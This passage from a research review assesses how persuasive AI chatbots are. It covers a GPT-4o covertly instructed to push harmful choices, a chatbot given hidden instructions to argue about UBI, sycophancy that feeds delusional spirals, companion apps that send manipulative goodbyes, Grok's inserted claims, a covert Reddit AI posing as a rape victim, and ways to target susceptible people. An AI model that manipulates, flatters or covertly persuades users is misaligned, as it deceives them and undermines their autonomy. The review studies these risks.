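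Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they liked the AI less over time but missed it more. The classification depends only on whether each measure rose or fell, so about a quarter of people would have fallen into this group if both had changed at random. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. Warm models led to about one extra case for every 23 people, and warm models combined with emotional topics led to one for every 11.

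The published results contain little evidence about persuasion. The reliance score includes a self-reported measure of compliance, a question about whether people had used the AI's information or acted on its advice that week. The only beliefs reported are about AI itself. People who talked to warm models became 4.9 points more inclined to think AI systems are conscious. Participants also discussed moral dilemmas and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity, and in the policy debates the AI argued for one side, but Kirk and colleagues held those results back for a separate paper.

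### Five days of personal advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI companion that remembers its user is more persuasive than one that starts afresh each day. In the study, 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the person. Five days is too short to show what happens in a long relationship with an AI.

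People felt closer to the AI with each session and said they were more willing to take its advice, whichever version they had. After the first conversation, however, people with either personalized version said they were less willing to follow the advice than the others were. The version with a memory had nothing stored at that point, so the instructions to personalize may have put people off.

Akbulut and colleagues measured compliance through a task as well as a questionnaire. At the end, participants had to list uses for a household object and could accept suggestions from the AI, some of which were impossible. Neither form of personalization made people accept more of the impossible suggestions. Participants whose AI had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (p = .027), but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests.

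After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend or an expert. Every participant used AI, so the study can't show how much of the change in these ratings came from the conversations rather than from answering the same questions repeatedly. The result bears on how often people might turn to AI, but the study did not test whether the AI could change anyone's beliefs about the world.

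### An AI with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, came closer to testing whether vulnerable people are easier to persuade. They gave 233 adults three imaginary decisions each, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about personal problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful option might be to buy a product that probably didn't exist, or to blame oneself for everything in a conflict.

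Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. A neutral version of the AI tried to help. A manipulative version had instructions to steer people toward a particular harmful option, and a second manipulative version had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and guilt. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option, including from another harmful option.

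| AI | Purchases | Personal problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with a list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

In a study by Sabour and colleagues, a manipulative AI led people to switch to harmful options more often than a neutral AI did, and the increase was almost the same for purchases (about 32 percentage points) as for personal problems (29). The increase for purchases may be smaller, because the paper's abstract gives the neutral rate as 35.8% instead of 28.3%. Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible when making purchases, but people also switched to harmful options more often for purchases than for personal problems with the neutral AI.

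People rarely noticed the manipulation. More than three-quarters of those who talked to a manipulative AI called it helpful. In the discussions of personal problems, fewer than 10% mentioned any sign of a hidden motive.

The researchers also looked for traits associated with worse decisions. People with lower self-esteem made more harmful switches when choosing purchases (p = .03), and people who felt more bound by social norms did better with personal problems (p = .008). But these were the only two significant results among 54 estimates for traits and other background variables across the two types of decision, and chance alone would produce two or three.

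Social support, the closest measure to loneliness, made no significant difference in either type of decision. The model tested only whether people with little support made worse decisions overall, including with the neutral AI. It had no interaction between support and manipulation, so the result doesn't show whether these people were more susceptible to manipulation.

The experiment was also too small to test whether social support changes the effect of manipulation. Judging by the precision of its other estimates, it could reliably have detected such an interaction for purchases only if each standard deviation of social support changed the effect by more than a third. For good ethical reasons, the researchers excluded anyone with a current mental or physical illness, which probably removed many of the most isolated people.

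### The missing test of loneliness

No published experiment seems to have measured people's loneliness, had an AI try to persuade them, and tested whether lonelier people were more persuaded. The Replika trial measured loneliness beforehand, but it examined whether vulnerable people were more open to the chatbot's effects on their social lives, not to persuasion.

Kirk and colleagues may already have the data to test whether warmth makes an AI more persuasive, and whether it does so especially for lonely people. They assigned warm and cold models at random, and their participants completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the month began. About 1,000 of the participants then debated policy with an AI, rating their support for the proposal before and after each conversation.

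A new experiment would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 2 points in the effect of a conversation for each standard deviation of loneliness. It would need about 12,500 to detect an increase of 1 point. These figures assume, as in the earlier calculations, that answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment for initial attitudes.

Loneliness could make a person more or less susceptible to AI persuasion. A lonely person may value the AI's approval and avoid contradicting it, and may have nobody to discuss its claims with afterwards. But someone looking for company may pay little attention to an argument about taxes, or resent it.

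### Rapport in advice and purchases

In debunking dialogues, sympathy without facts changed beliefs much less than facts did. That is good evidence about beliefs that facts can contradict, but no fact settles whether to forgive a friend or change careers. When people decide whether to follow advice on such questions, how much they like and trust the adviser may matter more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a plausible risk that advice may carry more emotional weight when it comes from an AI that someone sees as a confidant.

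In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, or, in a control group, about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving the AI personal information about the participant raised the figure for personal issues from 73.6% to 77.7%.

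People followed advice most often on problems of medium severity and least often on the most severe, though 62% still said they had followed it on those. People with severe problems may have been more cautious, or the advice may have been harder to carry out. The study deliberately excluded people in crisis and did not measure whether participants felt attached to the AI.

A friendly tone can even make an AI less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether an imaginary city should set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier, as a panel of experts recommended. An AI then argued against the experts. It was less persuasive when it used only a warm tone or only explanations tailored to the person's job or hobbies, but using both made it about as persuasive as using neither. With every version of the AI, most people who had approved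 the budget changed their minds, and neither feature detectably altered how many did. The warmth consisted of praise, greetings and emojis from an unfamiliar AI, which is very different from months of companionship.

Results on beliefs may also be a poor guide to behaviour. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the conversations that changed attitudes most did not win the most signatures. Rapport could therefore do little to make an argument about vaccines more persuasive but still make a request harder to refuse.

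Companion apps already try to persuade users to keep talking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit that found manipulative messages in five of six apps when users tried to say goodbye. An app might say that it will miss the user, or hint that it was about to reveal something. The review of anthropomorphism takes the absence of such messages in the sixth app, Flourish, as a sign that the tactic is a design choice.

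These studies suggest that a few minutes of friendliness add little to an AI's influence, even outside debunking. It is still unclear whether a long relationship adds more. Time alone is probably not enough, since *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports little effect from long exposure. Attachment seems more likely to affect decisions about the relationship itself, such as whether to pay for a subscription or stop using the app, than political views.

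### Delusional spirals

In a delusional spiral, a person voices an unlikely idea, the AI agrees, the person becomes more confident, and the AI agrees again. This counts as AI persuasion even though the person supplies the belief and nobody has told the AI what to argue for.

The harm comes from people treating the AI's agreement as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance they have made a great scientific discovery. They believe the AI is twice as likely to agree if they are right as if they are wrong, so each time it agrees, they double the odds that they are right.

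| Times the AI has agreed | Person's belief in the discovery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 98% |

If the AI would have agreed regardless, its agreement provides no evidence, and the belief should have stayed at 5%. Even if the AI's first answer was informative, asking the same question again provides almost no new evidence. Warmer models may make this worse. When Kirk and colleagues tested their model on standard questions, its score for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. Isolated people could also be more likely to enter a spiral because they have fewer people around to disagree with them.

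Doctors have published a few detailed cases. *You're Not Crazy* (Joseph Pierre and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs show that the chatbot encouraged the idea. She had also slept very little and was taking prescription stimulants, and either can contribute to psychosis. The delusions went away with treatment but later returned, when she was again short of sleep and still using chatbots.

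The case shows that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but not that she would have stayed well without it. The early signs of psychosis can include sleeplessness and an intense new interest, so the illness might have caused the long conversations rather than the reverse. Cases that reach the press or the courts are even harder to interpret, because journalists and lawyers choose the most striking ones and rarely have a complete record.

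Case reports also can't show how common the harm is. A 2019 meta-analysis by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues found that about 27 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. ChatGPT had about 800 million users in late 2025. If they developed psychotic disorders at the same rate, there would be about 4,000 new cases among them in an average week even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many of these people would have had recent conversations with ChatGPT that looked like a cause.

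In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million users, those percentages are about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates count people who show these signs while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to them, so they don't establish cause.

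Hospital records have a similar limit. Søren Østergaard and colleagues searched the notes of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often worse delusions. The true number could be higher, because doctors don't always ask about chatbots, or lower, because a chatbot mentioned in a patient's notes may not have caused the harm. A study could better test whether chatbot use contributes to psychosis by comparing the chatbot logs of people who had a first psychotic episode with those of similar people who stayed well. The logs would have to predate the first symptoms, because people who are already unwell may use chatbots more.

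### Adolescents and people in crisis

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations each week that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Talking to an AI may help some of them. Kirk and colleagues cite research that links companion chatbots to reduced suicidal thoughts, as well as lawsuits over the deaths of young users. The lawsuits contain one side's allegations, and even a complete transcript can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. It can show whether the chatbot discouraged them from seeking help, which is a serious failure whatever the outcome.

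Experiments can't easily fill this gap in the evidence, because researchers can't ethically let an AI try to manipulate someone in crisis. Sabour and colleagues screened out people who were ill, and Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults. Researchers could more safely test whether distressed people accept more of an AI's harmless suggestions than others do.

Most of the evidence on adolescents comes from surveys. In *Talk, Trust and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of American teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media, about 70% had used an AI companion. Among those aged 13 and 14, 27% trusted its advice, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. If trust makes teenagers easier to persuade, as it seems to for adults, the youngest users may be somewhat more susceptible. But the survey measured trust in general, not whether an AI's advice changed what teenagers believed or did.

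## Who meets AI persuasion in everyday use

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to talk to an AI about an assigned subject. In terms of the two-step account of persuasion, the experiments measured acceptance but not reception. Outside a study, someone has to start a conversation, the subject has to come up, and the AI has to take a side. A person who would change their mind easily in an experiment may never have such a conversation.

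### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla (November 2026), measured both steps in a field experiment. The researchers built a chatbot service with web search and voice input and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks using it for tasks such as planning trips, so that it was familiar before any persuasion began.

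The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks, and paid them $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It was told to bring up UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the person was already discussing a related topic such as jobs or taxes.

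Everyone else used the same chatbot without the instruction. During the final survey, the researchers assigned 632 of these people to have one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view on UBI. The other two groups had a conversation about autumn. About 81% of each group answered the survey. Velez and his co-authors chose UBI because politicians seldom discuss it, so few Americans have firm opinions about it, and because it fits naturally into conversations about money and work.

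| Outcome | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift toward the AI's side (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The effect of hidden persuasion was only just statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = .025), and none of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected an effect. Support for the monthly payment changed by an estimated 1 percentage point, with a plausible range of −1.6 to 3.7.

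### Rare and weak messages

The chatbot mentioned universal basic income (UBI) in only about 3.4% of the conversations it was supposed to influence. After five weeks, two-thirds of the people in the hidden persuasion group had not encountered the subject. The researchers then gave every participant an economics news story and suggested conversation topics, which created more chances for the chatbot to mention UBI, but 40% of the group still never saw it do so.

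Not every mention was an argument for the assigned side, because the chatbot often acknowledged the benefits of UBI before expressing doubts. Being in the hidden persuasion group raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, the average effect is 0.51 times the effect on the people reached, which must therefore be

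0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. The open conversation was roughly ten times as persuasive as eight weeks of hidden persuasion, and failing to reach half the group explains only a factor of two. If the rarity of the arguments were the whole explanation, reaching half the group should have produced an average effect of 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD, about five times the observed effect. Something else must explain that remaining factor of five.

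The arguments in the hidden persuasion conversations were probably too short. The sentences that named UBI totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. Some of the hidden conversations' effect may also have faded before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people who had an opening for a UBI conversation within 24 hours of the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, or two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. But these people differed from the others in when and how they used the chatbot, so this comparison isn't randomised.

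The two models the service used could persuade people. In a separate experiment, a single open conversation about UBI moved people by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. Secrecy alone doesn't seem to have been the obstacle either. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and had nearly disappeared by the final survey.

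The effect was not detectably larger among participants who heard more arguments about UBI. The third whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third. This is a weak test of repeated exposure, since the two groups differed by only about one short argument in eight weeks.

Participants noticed the bias. Compared with people who used the unmodified chatbot, the hidden persuasion group was 0.13 SD more inclined to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD more inclined to call it biased. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as other participants. The open conversation raised the sense of being persuaded by 1.55 SD. The hidden version was less noticeable mostly because it did less persuading, since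 the two were about equally noticeable relative to how far each moved opinion.

### Heavy users, trust and prior attitudes

Velez and colleagues examined 17 subgroups they had specified in advance. Hidden persuasion had a larger effect on people who had used the chatbot most during the first four weeks, and on those who had described themselves before the study as moderate users of AI. Most differences between subgroups were not statistically significant.

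The number of openings in people's conversations didn't predict the effect, so hearing more arguments might not explain why heavy users would move more. The result for moderate users also makes the pattern harder to explain. If heavy use made people more persuadable, the heaviest users should have moved most on both measures. With 17 subgroups, one or two may well stand out by chance. The question still matters for lonely people, who may talk to AI more than others do.

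People who trusted the chatbot beforehand moved by 0.060 SD and the others by 0.021 SD. The direction matches the results from debunking dialogues, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = .38). Judging by that p-value, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting only a difference of at least about 0.12 SD, more than three times the average effect.

The effect of hidden persuasion did not detectably depend on the strength of people's prior attitudes. The estimated change was −0.007 SD for each point further from the middle of the five-point scale (p = .80), but the experiment could have missed a change larger than the average effect. The open conversation was a better test because it moved people more. It had somewhat less effect on people with stronger views (p = .046), though this result was no longer significant without the participants who started out neutral.

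The group that was easier to persuade may have been persuaded less in practice. Supporters of UBI moved more than opponents in the open conversation (0.42 versus 0.22 SD), but opponents moved more under hidden persuasion (0.057 versus 0.022 SD). A likely reason is that the chatbot found it easier to slip in arguments for UBI than arguments against it, so opponents heard more arguments against their view than supporters did. The figures for hidden persuasion are too imprecise to settle this, but they illustrate how differences in the number of arguments people hear could reverse a ranking of who is most susceptible.

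### Who talks to AI about politics

A chatbot has the best chance of influencing someone's politics when that person raises the subject, which is uncommon. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week before the elections. In the United States, 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, including schoolwork and questions about government services. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for.

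A user with average interests who has ten conversations a week would have one about elections roughly every 20 weeks. In practice, political conversations are probably concentrated among people who follow politics closely, and Velez and colleagues point out that such people's attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. The people who would be easiest to persuade tend to ask about other topics.

The invented numbers below show what this does to the total effect.

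| Group | Share of population | Chance of a political conversation | Change of opinion if they have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow politics closely | 10% | 50% | 3 points |
| Everyone else | 90% | 5% | 10 points |

Suppose a conversation with an AI shifts the views of 10% of people by 3 points and the other 90% by 10 points, and that in everyday life half of the first group but only 5% of the second would have one. An experiment that gave everyone a conversation would find an average effect of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.3 points. In everyday life, the average effect across the population would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.6 points. This is lower than the 0.9 points obtained by multiplying the experimental average by the 9.5% of people who would have a conversation, because over half of the conversations would involve the people who are hardest to persuade.

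Even someone who follows politics closely can have no opinion about a candidate for county judge. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people used Claude to get information, but they were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or choosing in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters have heard few arguments about these contests, and the Massachusetts experiment on psychedelics found large effects on a ballot measure. People who are hard to persuade about the presidency could therefore be easy to persuade about contests further down the ballot.

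Political use also rises around elections. On Election Day in November 2026, about 10% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share a few weeks before. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a 2026 analysis from the newsletter Free Systems, found a smaller rise around the spring primaries. In states that held a primary in May, the share of conversations about politics was about 20% higher than it would have been otherwise. Only 3% of political conversations that spring ended in advice or a recommendation.

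AI may still influence people often even if it rarely gives advice, because much of the persuasion in experiments comes from factual claims. In a comment below the Free Systems analysis, a reader argues that information may affect people more when they have asked for it, since they tend to ask about things they are unsure of. Experiments that assign topics would miss this effect. Velez and colleagues let people choose what to discuss, but their chatbot brought up UBI in passing rather than waiting to be asked.

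### The cost of reaching voters

Political campaigns can't wait for people to raise the right subject, so they have to pay for attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, combined the cost of reaching voters with how much the message persuades them. They first ran two experiments with 10,417 people in total. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to some participants for lower state college tuition for illegal immigrants, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported the policy. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points, and more than half of each effect remained after five weeks. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

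A simulation estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with an LLM and $100 with traditional campaign methods. (Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives the upper LLM figure in the published version as $75.) The calculation divides the cost of getting one person to take part by the chance that taking part changes that person's mind. For example, if a campaign pays $7 per conversation and one in ten succeeds, each persuaded voter costs $70.

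More persuasive models reduce the cost per persuaded voter. In the later benchmark by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support for the same tuition policy by 22 points, well ahead of the campaign video. If all else in the calculation stayed the same, an increase from 13 to 22 points would lower the cost to about $28 to $44.

But a low price per voter helps little if few voters take part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues concluded that campaigns could reach many people much more easily with traditional methods. An advertisement can interrupt a programme someone is already watching, while a conversation needs that person to reply. The field experiment on UBI enrolled only 4,423 of the 4.97 million voters it invited, fewer than one in a thousand, even though it offered payment and a free AI service.

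Some campaigns tried chatbots in the 2026 midterms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that can hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day, to find out what they care about and sometimes to change their minds. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people who work in political texting expect AI to transform it, while others consider political texts an annoyance that AI won't fix.

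In one campaign cited in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), only 1.7% of people responded, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 voters would get 1,700 replies, and 170 to 340 people would stay engaged that long. Even if the AI persuaded 13% of everyone who replied, it would win over about 220 people. People who answer a campaign's texts may also be unusually interested in politics, which would make 13% optimistic.

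### Do laboratory effects carry over?

Some commentators doubt that persuasive AI will influence society much, because people's attention is hard to get. Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that LLMs are very persuasive in experiments. But in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he calls this the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is harder, he argues, and changing a view they already have is harder still.

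Tadepalli argues that studies test "easy-mode persuasion", because participants volunteer their attention, may not hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default. If AI were as persuasive in the real world, Tadepalli argues, there should be some sign of it by now. US campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence campaigns that used ChatGPT found that none had gained traction with real audiences.

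This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the field experiment. An AI-generated advertisement doesn't hold a conversation, so its failure reveals little about chatbots. Polls can miss by several points for many reasons, and a four-point error could hide a one-point AI effect. OpenAI published its first report in 2024, before the most persuasive models existed.

Forethought, a research organisation, takes a similar but less confident position in its newsletter. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) puts AI's overall ability to persuade somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional, giving more weight to AI's apparent lack of real-world influence than to experiments in which it beat experts.

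But Linch also describes a case in which AI did better outside the laboratory. In OpenAI's tests, people rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich later had GPT-4o post covertly on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, and its accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users. The first percentile is based on ratings and the second on minds changed, so they are not directly comparable. The accounts also lied about who they were, in one case posing as a rape victim, which most experiments would not allow. And because the forum's members come looking for counterarguments, the AI did not have to overcome the usual difficulty of getting people to read its arguments. People who seek out disagreement online may therefore encounter more AI persuasion than people who never discuss politics.

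Small effects could still matter in a close election. If 30% of voters used the same chatbot and a hidden instruction made 1% of them switch from one candidate to the other, 0.3% of all votes would change. That would move the margin by 0.6 percentage points, enough to decide a very tight race. Changing an instruction also costs a company almost nothing, while a campaign has to pay for every advertisement. But the 1-point effect on support for UBI was not distinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues also expect hidden persuasion to have less effect on a polarized issue or in a prominent election.

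The experiment may also understate what a determined company could do. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, but further training can make a model more persuasive. People are also using AI for more purposes, which creates more opportunities to persuade them. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users. However, the payments and suggested topics probably gave the chatbot more opportunities than it would normally have.

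A company could instead have its chatbot argue more often or more openly, but people would be more likely to notice. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users quickly noticed. Outsiders can also look for subtler bias by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change.

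Open persuasion might also drive users away. Velez and colleagues used the instruction for open persuasion to generate new replies to participants' real opening messages. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored these 0.41 SD lower than the replies with hidden persuasion. If users who dislike an openly partisan AI stop using it, most of those who remain will already agree with it. The AI would then have few opinions left to change, but in the petition experiments, AI most often persuaded people to act when they already agreed.

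## Whether susceptible people can be found and targeted

Targeting means choosing whom to address based on their predicted susceptibility. Personalization means adapting a message to what the persuader knows about its recipient. Campaigners often call both "microtargeting", but each works only if people differ in a particular way. The invented numbers below show how many points each of two people would move after each of two messages.

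| Situation | Person | Message 1 | Message 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People differ in susceptibility | Ann | 12 | 9 |
| People differ in susceptibility | Ben | 5 | 2 |
| People differ in which message suits them | Ann | 10 | 6 |
| People differ in which message suits them | Ben | 6 | 10 |

When Ann is generally more susceptible than Ben, targeting her is more effective than targeting him, but personalizing the message doesn't help because message 1 works better on both. When different messages suit them, giving each person the one that works better on them raises the average shift from 8 points to 10, but neither is a better target than the other.

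### Choosing whom to address

Suppose a campaign can afford conversations with only some of the people on a list. It predicts how far each person would move and addresses those at the top. Compared with addressing people at random, the average gain per conversation is

gain = SD of individual effects × correlation between predicted and true effects × selection intensity

The SD of individual effects measures how much people really differ in susceptibility, and the correlation measures how well the predictions track those differences. Selection intensity is how many standard deviations the selected group's average prediction is above everyone's average. If the predictions follow a bell curve, selection intensity is 0.8 for the top half, 1.4 for the top fifth and 2.1 for the top 5%. Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much a herd will improve if only the best animals reproduce.

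As an illustration, suppose individual effects have an SD of 4 points, predictions correlate with them at 0.3, and the campaign addresses the top 20%. The gain is then

4 × 0.3 × 1.4 ≈ 1.7 points

If an average conversation moves people by 9.4 points, as in the large British experiments, the selected people would move by about 11.1 points. The campaign would get 18% more persuasion from the same number of conversations. Perfect predictions would raise the gain from about 1.7 points to 5.6.

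Targeting saves money only if each conversation costs something. A company that changes its chatbot's hidden instructions pays nothing extra per user, so it would persuade more people by addressing everyone. It might still target only a susceptible minority to avoid getting caught, because outsiders who test the chatbot with their own questions might never see the biased answers.

### Estimating differences nobody can observe

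Researchers can't observe the effect on any one person, so they have to estimate indirectly how much the effect varies from person to person. They can compare the spread of answers in the treatment and control groups, but they learn little from this.

Suppose final ratings have an SD of 20 points in the control group and 20.4 in the treatment group. If the effect on each person is unrelated to what that person would otherwise have thought, the variances add up, and the SD of the effects is

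√(20.4² − 20²) ≈ 4 points

An experiment would need about 39,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference in spread. Even then, the result would depend on an assumption that nobody can check about how the conversation changed people's order on the scale. The same two spreads imply that the effect's SD across people is only 0.4 if everyone stayed in the same order, or an absurd 40.4 if the order exactly reversed.

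The formula requires only the product of the SD and the correlation. That product is the change in the treatment effect for each SD of the predictor, which is what a test of an interaction estimates. The moderators from the debunking dialogues can therefore be converted directly into gains from targeting.

| People addressed | Change in effect per SD (points) | Gain from choosing the top fifth (points) | 95% interval for the gain |
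|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 0.4 | 0.6 | −3.5 to 4.6 |
| Least educated | 2.6 | 3.6 | −0.1 to 7.4 |
| Most open-minded | 3.7 | 5.2 | 0.7 to 9.8 |

Trust in AI is the best-supported moderator. Each additional point of trust on a seven-point scale added 2.13 points to the persuasive effect. Assuming trust scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, targeting the most trusting fifth of people would raise the average effect by about 4.5 points.

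These gains are mostly larger than the 1.7 points in the illustration, but chance has probably inflated the largest ones. In the dialogues, the AI argued against false beliefs, so the same traits might predict much less when an AI argues about taxes. A campaign would have to test its predictions on people whose data it had not used to make them.

The simplest way to choose targets is by their existing opinion, which requires no psychological profile. In the British experiments, people who initially disagreed with the AI's position moved nearly 6 points more than the average, though ceiling effects may explain part of that. The petition experiments suggest that a campaign seeking signatures would do better to target supporters.

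### Why predicting reported change is not enough

The Italian Talk2AI study, which followed people through four weekly conversations, seems to offer a much better prediction. Carrillo and colleagues' model explained 34% of the variation in reported opinion change, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.58 between predictions and answers. It would be a mistake to use 0.58 in the illustration, where it would give a gain of 3.2 points.

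The formula needs a correlation with the effect of the conversation. A person's report of having changed also depends on how readily they credit an AI with influencing them, how they use the scale, and what else happened to them that week. Suppose the true effects have an SD of 4 points and all these other influences together have an SD of 20. Reported change then correlates with the true effect at only

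4 / √(4² + 20²) ≈ 0.2

If the model predicts the true effect no better than it predicts the rest of the answer, its correlation with the true effect is 0.58 × 0.2, or about 0.11, and the gain from targeting falls to about 0.6 points. If the model had learned only which people tend to give an AI credit, targeting would produce no gain.

Some of the inputs Carrillo and colleagues considered for the model also can't be known before choosing whom to address, such as the emotional tone of the LLM's replies and the length of participants' final comments.

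Researchers could test whether susceptible people can be identified by predicting how susceptible each person in a new sample is, randomly assigning them to a persuasive or control conversation, and checking whether the persuasive conversation changes opinions more, relative to the control, among those predicted to be more susceptible. Marketers call this uplift modelling and use it to avoid spending money on customers who would have bought the product anyway.

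### What personal data adds to a message

The best-known evidence for personalization comes from a debate experiment with 900 Americans, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned each person an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant, and a side to argue on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

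The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the other side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to 23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to 77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | 26.0% to 160.7% |

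The 81% figure combines the effect of personal data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4, but other researchers sometimes treat it as the effect of personalization alone. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, describes it as the advantage over "a persuader operating without personalization data", without mentioning that this persuader was human.

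Isolating the effect of personalization requires comparing the two versions of GPT-4. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives odds about 49% higher with personal data. The difference was statistically significant (p = .04), but judging by the p-value, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 117%. Only 150 people debated each version.

Three later or larger sets of experiments found much smaller effects. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words for 8,587 Americans. Some messages used between one and nine of the reader's real attributes, some used wrong attributes, and some used none. The table shows the shift in support compared with a control group.

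| Issue | No attributes (points) | Correct attributes (points) | Wrong attributes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

The personalized messages were slightly less persuasive on average than the general ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .226). They did clearly worse on China and NATO. Each additional attribute changed the effect by only 0.13 points (p = .20). Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have had a poor grasp of what particular groups believe, or may have reduced them to stereotypes that put readers off.

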